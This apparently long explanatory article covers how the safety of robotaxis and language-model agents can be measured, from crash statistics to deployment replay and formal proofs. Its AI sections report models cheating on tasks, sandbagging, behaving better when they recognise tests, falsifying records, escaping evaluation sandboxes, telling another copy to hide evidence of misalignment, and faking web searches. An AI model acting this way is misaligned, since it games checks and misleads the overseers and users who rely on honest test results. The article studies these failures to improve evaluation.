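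Sifakis sets a stricter target for safety-critical tasks, about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and thinks AI components cannot currently meet it. The rule of three implies that demonstrating this rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one machine. At 25 mph, the target is equivalent to one failure in 2.5 billion miles. If a failure means a death, this is about 27 times stricter than the human record.

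A fleet of 4,000 cars could drive 300 million hours in under nine years, but its engineers would have to leave the software unchanged the whole time.

### Two arguments from 1993

Software engineers knew about this problem long before self-driving cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that the reliability of life-critical software can't be measured by testing, because the tests would take far too long. They also examined the popular workaround of running several independently written versions of a program and choosing the output by vote.

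Suppose three versions each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, two of them fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours, which is close to Sifakis's target. Testers could confirm each version's failure rate in a few years. But in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers can find out how often two particular versions fail together only by testing them together, which takes as long as testing any other ultra-reliable system.

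Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics. In this approach, an assessor starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no preference among the rates and then sees t hours without a failure, they should believe that the system will survive another s hours with probability t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, they should therefore give the system only an even chance of surviving another thousand.

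They considered whether good development practice, experience with similar products or a record of successful debugging could make up the difference, and concluded that such evidence falls far short. Debugging gives diminishing returns because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Edward Adams found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in large IBM products each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

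Neither paper ruled out ultra-reliable software. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but its users cannot learn this from tests alone.

### Using what the assessor already believes

By the time a car drives on public roads, its developers have usually simulated it, reviewed its design and perhaps proved some of its parts correct. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence, but it normally requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could defend so much detail.

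Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only one or two statements that the assessor can defend. It then uses the set of beliefs consistent with those statements that gives the most pessimistic result. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, h. In the worst case, the only two possibilities are a rate of exactly h/10 and a rate just above h, where a car deadlier than human drivers has the best chance of a clean record. Her odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1, and n miles without a death multiply them by e^(0.9hn). They have to reach 19 to 1 for her to be 95% sure that the car is no deadlier than human drivers.

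| Initial confidence that the rate is at most h/10 | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at most h |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence can therefore make most of the driving unnecessary. But suppose the assessor can say only that she is 90% sure the rate is below h. In the worst case, the car's rate is either just below h or just above it. Clean miles cannot distinguish these, so her confidence stays at 90% however far the car drives.

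For Sifakis's target, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the failure rate is ten times better than required still needs 83 million hours without a failure, or about 9,500 years for one machine. She also has to justify the 90%, and with a learned component she would have to do that mostly from simulations and tests.

### When miles are not like coin tosses

These calculations assume that the system and driving conditions stay the same for every mile, that failures are independent, and that somebody records every failure. None of these assumptions holds fully on real roads.

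The system changes with every software update. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, up from the 170.7 million that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports for the end of 2025. The increase averages nearly 17 million miles a month. If Waymo replaced its software every month and a version had no deaths, the upper limit on that version's death rate would still be about 18 per 100 million miles, sixteen times the human rate.

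Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and explains that separating them by release would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but an average over past versions can hide a new version that is worse. A month is long enough to notice a large change in the rate of common crashes. At Waymo's average rate, there would be about 11 crashes with injuries in 17 million miles, and a version with three times that rate would have about 34.

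Engineers can carry over confidence from an old version only to the extent that they trust the update. If an assessor is 95% sure that a car meets its target, and 99% sure that each monthly update makes it no worse, then after a year without new evidence the most she can guarantee is 83% confidence that the car still meets the target.

Driving conditions differ from place to place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where it operates and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways, and none of its main cities gets much snow. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service to fix how the cars handled construction sites, a problem that testing on city streets could not have revealed.

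Failures are correlated when thousands of cars run the same software. In the San Francisco power cut, they all met the same problem during the same hours. The number of trials for that hazard is the number of power cuts, which may be one or two, so the hundreds of millions of other miles add almost no evidence about it.

Records are also incomplete. American companies must report crashes to the road safety agency NHTSA, but a robotaxi that blocks a road without touching anything may not appear in crash statistics. Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify these descriptions and compared the results with the structured data in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The language model classified only seven of them that way from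 the description.

Test miles with a safety driver are useful for finding errors, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the car would crash without a driver, because the driver prevents some crashes. If she catches 19 out of 20 errors that would cause a crash, the car will crash a twentieth as often as it would without her. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done if she had not intervened, but the result then depends on the simulator.

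### Waymo's crashes

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the 95% intervals are calculated with the standard statistical method Waymo uses for rare events.

| Crashes with | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
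| any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |

The reductions are 82%, 82% and 95%. Chance cannot explain them, since the upper end of each interval is far below the human rate. The count of three could rise, because Waymo classifies some cases as unknown until it obtains the police report. If the count rose to nine, the reduction would fall from 95% to 84%.

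The method has passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo updates the online figures without a new review each time, but it publishes the mileage and crash lists so others can repeat the calculation.

Waymo's total is now almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but it has not met RAND's test, which requires driving those miles without a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

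RAND's human rate is also too low to use as a benchmark for a fleet. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. National death rates divide by the miles of all vehicles, while a company counts every crash that involves one of its vehicles and divides by only that fleet's miles. A fleet that drove exactly like people would therefore be involved in more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo avoids this mismatch by counting crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

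### How good are the human benchmarks?

For years the main weakness of this evidence was that it came from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded this while defending the company's record, and noted that outsiders could have used the same data.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in 977 crash reports from several companies. They removed incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened under manual control. For each remaining crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The paper is a preprint and covers crashes only through 2024.

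Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, who would have had about 200 over the same distance. The judgements are subjective, but the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 136 of Waymo's crashes. This is good evidence that the reduction does not depend on Waymo's own method, though the mileage and most of the crash descriptions come from the company.

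The results for individual cities are less stable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it found that Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes and a later period.

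Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human drivers it is compared with. Across cities, Waymo's injury crash rate varies from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71.

People also fail to report about a third of their injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human crash rate upward. The adjustment is based on a national average, which may not fit every city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

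Empty cars create a subtler problem for injury comparisons, because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that, in crashes above a severity threshold from 2021 to 2024, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the automated vehicle was occupied, the share was 44%. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. They can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

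Some critics object to using the average human driver as the standard, which Streetsblog USA calls far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If those crashes disappeared and people drove almost as many miles, the rate to beat would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and RAND's figure of 275 million miles would rise to about 466 million. Nobody can calculate the rate for sober, attentive drivers properly, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

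### A simulated careful driver

Waymo compares its software with a model of a competent driver, such as the always attentive driver it described in 2022. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, which researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology developed together. Waymo (2026) calls this model ReD, for "reference driver", and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

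The simulated driver estimates another car's position and speed from how large the car looks and how quickly its image grows, and it does not detect very slow growth. At first it expects other drivers to obey the rules. If an oncoming car crosses into its lane, evidence against its current plan builds up. The driver chooses a new plan, from a limited number of candidates, only when this evidence reaches a threshold. It also needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

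Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested the model, unchanged, on a third situation, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. It closely reproduced when people reacted and what they did, which suggests that it does more than fit the first two situations.

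Engineers can put the reference driver into the same simulated situations as the car and find failures that don't show up in an average crash rate. But in all three tests, the other vehicle does not react to the driver, and none of the tests includes a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two of them rely on people in driving simulators, who may behave differently when their lives are at stake. The company whose cars are judged against the model also helped to build it, so regulators would want others to test the model.

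### Companies with smaller records

Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Even if every mile had been driverless and free of deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, 27 times the human rate.

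Ten million miles would be enough to learn something about injuries. At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for Austin, human drivers would be expected to have about 32 injury crashes over that distance, so a reduction like Waymo's would be easy to see if Tesla published its driverless mileage.

Amazon's Zoox had only about 100 of its purpose-built vehicles when the website Understanding Robots compared the companies in 2026, and its Las Vegas service drove between fixed destinations. IIHS counted ten Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and the crash count means very little without the mileage. Ten crashes would be about two and a half times the human rate implied by the IIHS study if Zoox had driven one million miles, but a quarter of that rate if it had driven ten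 million.

### Learning from release in stages

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the safety of self-driving cars accurately until very many of them were on the roads. Waymo's record confirms this. The company now drives RAND's 275 million miles in about sixteen months, but only because cities have already admitted thousands of its cars, so the evidence that might justify a large deployment comes from the deployment itself.

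A company needs road miles to show that its cars are safe enough for the road. Releasing the cars in stages partly solves this circular problem. After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate is no higher than that, the company should expect at most about three failures over the next n miles. A company that doubles its total miles at each stage therefore never takes a much larger risk than at the stage before, as long as it stops when failures appear. Starting from one million failure-free miles, eight doublings bring the total to 256 million.

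Waymo has expanded in roughly this way, though often faster. Teoh and colleagues report that its driverless miles in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. In the early stages, when deaths are too rare to give a useful rate, more common events such as minor crashes can guide expansion.

The doubling argument works only if each stage resembles the next. Understanding Robots notes that a good record may not carry over from a few chosen routes to a whole city, or from driving with safety drivers to driving without them. Minor crashes may also be a poor guide to serious ones. In 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her along the road. A robotaxi could handle thousands of minor crashes well and still drag someone, because the error lies in what it does after the impact.

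Early field testing also raises a moral problem because it puts people on the street at risk, and few of them have agreed to take part. But if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, waiting also exposes people to avoidable risk.

### Comparative safety and unknown faults

Waymo's record and an independent study both support the claim that robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same places. Police reports, injuries and airbag deployments were enough to identify the failures, so neither analysis needed a model of the street or a definition of correct perception. If "safe" means this lower injury rate, Sifakis is wrong to argue that nobody has a scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe without a coverage criterion.

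He is right if "safe" means that the cars have no dangerous behaviours, or that they meet his target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A fault that causes a crash once in a billion miles has a 24% chance of appearing in 271 million miles. If the software had five such faults, Waymo would probably have seen one or two of them by now, and could fix those without learning anything about the others.

Faults that rare hardly matter to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver today, but they would matter more if their trigger became common. A new city might have a confusing road layout on every corner, or an attacker might find a sign that makes the cars accelerate and put up a hundred copies. The measured crash rate would then no longer apply, even though the software was the same.

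## Language models and agents: when test behaviour may not carry over

People can agree on what counts as a car crash, and engineers can at least list the kinds of road on which a car will drive. General-purpose language models have no comparable definition of failure or list of conditions, because people use the same model to draft wills, explain fractions and repair databases.

Suppose a railway company has a language model answer emails from passengers who want refunds. The model can look up bookings, issue payments and send replies. Developers use the word "agent" for a model that works through a task in many steps with tools like these. The word has a broader meaning in Sifakis's papers.

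Passengers can write anything, so engineers can't define the set of emails that the agent must handle correctly, just as they can't define the set of images that show a pedestrian. A program can check whether a £40 payment follows the refund rules, but somebody has to read the reply to a passenger who missed a funeral to judge whether it was considerate. In Sifakis's terms, only the payment is technical. The model's developers have never seen the railway's booking system, and the railway's engineers did not train the model. Even if each side described its own part perfectly, nobody would have described how the two interact.

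The agent can also change without an update. If it keeps notes on past cases, after a month of handling refunds it will be in a different state from the one its testers examined. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can specify the inputs and that the system's connections to other systems stay fixed. It concludes that agents weaken all eight. Researchers have paid little attention to change over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and finds 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether evidence stays valid.

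### What benchmarks, simulated users and sandboxes replace

Testers of language models use substitutes for what they can't bring into a test. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, replaces the requests people will send. A simulated user, usually a second language model with instructions such as "you are angry about a cancelled train", replaces the human user. A sandbox is a closed-off computer environment, which might contain a copy of a train booking system with invented passengers.

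Each of these models part of the environment and can leave things out. The simulated passenger has only the information the tester wrote down, so it may not attach a photograph of the wrong ticket or change its mind twice, as a real passenger might. The invented bookings may lack the duplicate records that the real system has built up over twenty years.

Sandbox testing also assumes that nothing inside the sandbox can affect anything outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes, which Richard and colleagues treat as symptoms of testing that is still largely ad hoc. AFP and Anadolu Agency reported that agents under evaluation at the two companies had reached the systems of real organisations. The assumed boundary of a test environment is therefore another model that nobody has proved correct. If it is wrong, the test also loses the main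 advantage of simulation, which is that failures hurt nobody.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Suppose a model gives bad answers to 10% of legal questions and 1% of requests to rewrite a paragraph. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, it fails 5.5% of the time. If only 2% of real requests are legal questions and the rest are rewrites, it fails 1.2% of the time in use. Both rates are correct, and they differ because the benchmark's designer chose a different mix of requests from the one users send.

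Testers could correct for this by weighting each kind of request by its real frequency, as importance sampling does for simulated crashes. But they would need to know those frequencies, and the benchmark's legal questions would have to resemble the ones people ask. Benchmark authors usually pick questions because they are hard, easy to score or likely to cause trouble, so the questions are not a random sample of real requests.

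A model can fail far more often on a safety test than in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, compares failure rates in ChatGPT conversations with results from Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test made up of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the test prompts about hate, but only 0.039% of its replies to users contained unsafe content of this kind, a rate about 146 times lower.

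This test often failed to show which model was better, although a test can exaggerate every failure rate and still rank models correctly. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to the test prompts on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, four successive models all gave 0% unsafe answers in the test, while their rates in real use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000.

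### When the scoring decides the result

Even when a task has a definite answer, testers may disagree about whether a run passed. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

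GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, such as extracting the hidden answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
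| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model and its runs are the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. None of the three rules is clearly right. Stealing the answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task. Leaving those runs out avoids having to count them as successes or failures, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the figures robust. The two lower ones also depend on catching the cheating, since a run with unnoticed cheating counts as a success.

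Sifakis writes that today's agents provide only "low-reliability services", such as reserving a restaurant table or summarising a document. His examples are out of date for software, where even METR's lowest estimate puts the 50% horizon at tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. But a model fails about half of the tasks of that length, so METR's figures do not contradict him about reliability.

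### What happens if a model recognises a test

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and they can often detect from a prompt that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model may therefore behave better during a test even if nobody programmed it to, whereas a car's software would do so only if somebody had.

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1%, but it detects 80% of tests and never fails in those. It can then fail only in the other 20%, so the measured failure rate is 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, or about two failures in 1,000 tests instead of ten. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

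A run of tests without failures is also weaker evidence if the model recognised some of them as tests. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.1%. If the model recognised 2,400 of them, only the other 600 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit rises to 0.5%.

A tester could correct the measured failure rate if she knew how much the model's recognition of tests lowers it. Let p be the true failure rate, r the share of tests that the model recognises, and a the share of failures in those tests that recognition prevents. The measured rate is then p(1 − ra). If p is 1% and r is 99%, the measured rate is 0.01% if recognition prevents every failure and about 0.9% if it prevents one in ten. Researchers have learned a lot about how often models recognise tests, but they still disagree about what share of failures this prevents.

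A model that recognises it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would in real use, because its simulated actions have no real consequences. On tests of ability, a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In one test, the model learns that a high score will stop its developers from releasing it. The released version of OpenAI's o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of runs of that test.

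### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of o3, a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They examined a stage of its training that aimed only to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During this stage, the share of test runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

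In March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya gave more detail in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog. The model had not trained on alignment tests, so it did not learn the habit from them. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but on both kinds of test the model wrote more about how somebody might be grading or monitoring it, which the post calls metagaming. The figures of 2% and 20.6% come from a single training run, but OpenAI saw metagaming increase in more recent runs too.

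These figures count only what a model writes without prompting. Models recognise far more tests when asked directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families was the best at this.

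Williams and colleagues found even higher rates for GPT-5.2. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many clues were simple, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The model's own reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. So r could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, depending on whether it measures how often the model mentions a test unprompted or how often it can recognise one.

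In June 2026, Anthropic reported the same problem in newer models. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. It also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and said this awareness was "not always verbalized".

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Studies conflict on how much models' written statements about being tested affect their behaviour. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing such statements in their written reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who tried similar edits with open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found small effects at most.

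The models differ, which may explain the conflict. Deleting a sentence about a test also may not remove the model's recognition of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models and found that the internal activity of each differed between tests and ordinary conversations. Yet for every model, a judge found no sign in at least 93.9% of answers that the model knew it was in a test. The internal activity hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, though there were few such answers to predict. If a model can recognise a test without saying so, small effects from editing the text don't show that recognition has small effects.

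Other experiments intervene directly on a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This shows that the effect can exist and that testers with access to a model's internals can sometimes remove it, but not how large the effect is in models not trained this way. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore recommends distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

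Improvement is also hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of the ability training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned to stop writing about the test. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. On that view, neither bad results nor very good ones are reassuring on their own.

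According to a 2026 Anthropic report cited by Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often produced statements that it was being tested.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct remedy is to build the test from real use. Williams and colleagues take random conversations between users and the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for twenty kinds of failure. The share of replies with each failure is the forecast of its rate after release, which the same checker later measures.

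They forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in use, although they had improved the method after its release. The table gives some of the results, as failures per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
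| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, Williams and colleagues could compare replay with Challenging Prompts in 13 cases where a failure rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Overall, Replay did not beat the much simpler forecast that the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one. Replay's forecast was closer in seven of the nine categories of forbidden content that Challenging Prompts also covers, but in only four of the other eleven categories, which include deceiving users about tools. This is partly because many failure rates hardly changed between the two models, so a forecast of no change was already close. Replay was closer in eight of the eleven categories where the rate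 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and accurate forecasts matter more there.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They calculate that without those differences, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but they made the calculation after seeing the results.

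Replay also removes most of the clues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in that experiment, whereas a new model tested before release must continue conversations containing its predecessor's replies. Li and colleagues found that Claude's transcripts looked more like real use to every model they tested, and that regenerating as many as the last nine messages did not remove such differences. A new model might therefore still detect something odd, though this is probably less likely when its predecessor comes from the same family.

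### Replaying agents

Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things. If the railway's new agent reran last month's cases on the live system, it might pay every refund twice. Williams and colleagues, in their experiments with coding agents, had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model that saw one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. A judge that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time.

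When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, it failed about as often as in the real ones. This supports the simulation but does not test a forecast for a different model. The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice differences the judge missed.

Developers can also let their own employees use a new model first and monitor how it behaves. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with finding real incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Monitoring can find such behaviour even when nobody has thought to write a test for it. But programmers at an AI company are not a random sample of users, and their use won't cover some situations that the public brings to a model, such as a complaint to a railway about a missed funeral.

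Outsiders usually don't have access to the company's conversations or its employees. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for recent OpenAI models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the rest, as might be expected from a collection of mostly short chats.

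Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge might be "marking its own homework". A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this check would not detect any bias the two judges share.

### Text is cheap to test

Language models are much easier to test than self-driving cars in one respect, because developers can log a conversation and give a new model exactly the same text. A recorded drive is less useful because the other drivers would have reacted differently if the car had behaved differently. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If a developer replays a million randomly chosen conversations and finds no failure of some kind, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate below three per million for users like those in the sample. The developer can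 repeat this test for every new version, while Waymo needs months of driving to learn much about one version.

Sifakis wrote in 2023 that he saw no objective evidence about ChatGPT and no sound method for sampling images or driving scenarios. Forecasting failure rates from real conversations answers part of this. Drawing conversations at random from real use is a sound way to sample chat, and a forecast that anyone with the data can check after release is objective evidence. But a judge still has to decide what counts as a failure, and a judge that overlooks a failure before release will probably overlook it afterwards too. The forecast can then match the observed failure rate perfectly even though both are wrong.

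Random sampling also has little chance of finding very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, but as with simulated cars, this works only for dangers that testers know how to make more common. OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, though these are the tests that models recognise most easily.

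Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them. Passengers who know that the railway's agent can only answer questions won't ask it to rebook a family of five through three countries, so the company will have no such requests to replay when the agent gains that ability.

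## Proofs about parts, runtime monitors and proposed world models

The railway's engineers can't replay requests that passengers haven't made yet, but they can rule out some of the agent's responses in advance. If the payment system rejects any refund above the ticket price and any second refund for the same ticket, the agent cannot overpay a passenger, whatever the passenger writes and however the language model interprets it. To prove this, the engineers only need to model a few lines of ordinary code, not the passengers or the network.

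They can't prove in this way that the agent's replies are considerate. But engineers who build cars, trains and aircraft use the same approach, proving what they can about the parts they understand and stating what they assume about the rest.

### Proofs that assume the learned parts work

Sifakis and Harel recommend hybrid designs, which combine neural networks with conventional software. Engineers apply relative verification to these designs by stating a condition A on the neural networks' output and proving that the conventional software guarantees a property P whenever A holds. P can then fail only when A fails, so the probability that P fails is at most the probability that A fails.

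The choice of A greatly affects how often it fails. If every error made by the earlier perception network consists of missing the car ahead, then "the network never misses the car ahead" fails an average of 3.6 times an hour. The engineers could instead design the software to tolerate two missed frames in a row, so that A becomes "the network never misses the car ahead in three frames in a row". If the errors are independent, A then fails about once in 28 million hours.

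Real errors cluster, though. If a miss is followed by another miss nine times out of ten, the average run lasts ten frames, and the weaker condition fails about once every three and a half hours. The proof about the software is the same whether or not errors cluster, so the engineers have to measure the clustering to find out how much assurance it gives.

For the conventional parts, engineers can sometimes prove a property of all runs by testing alone, provided they know a limit on the number of states. Testing cannot do this in general. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes test suites that every correct program passes and every faulty one fails, under certain assumptions. The main assumptions limit how many states the program has and in what ways its decisions can be wrong. Inputs such as speed can take infinitely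 many values, so testers group the values that should lead to the same output and test representatives from each group. The traffic-light program with the hidden cycle counter would violate the assumption about states, but an engineer with the source code can check for such a counter.

Eder and colleagues give the example of a freight train controller that chooses ten times a second whether to accelerate, coast or brake. One of its inputs is 1 if a sensor detects an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Tests of this kind can prove that the controller brakes whenever the input is 1, but not that the input is 1 when a cow is standing on the track. They therefore also want engineers to test the whole system in simulation and on the real train.

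### Calculating a safe following distance

The best-known proof of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its simplest part is a rule for how far a car must stay behind the one in front.

Let v be the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a reaction time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. After that it brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B. The minimum safe distance is then

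d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

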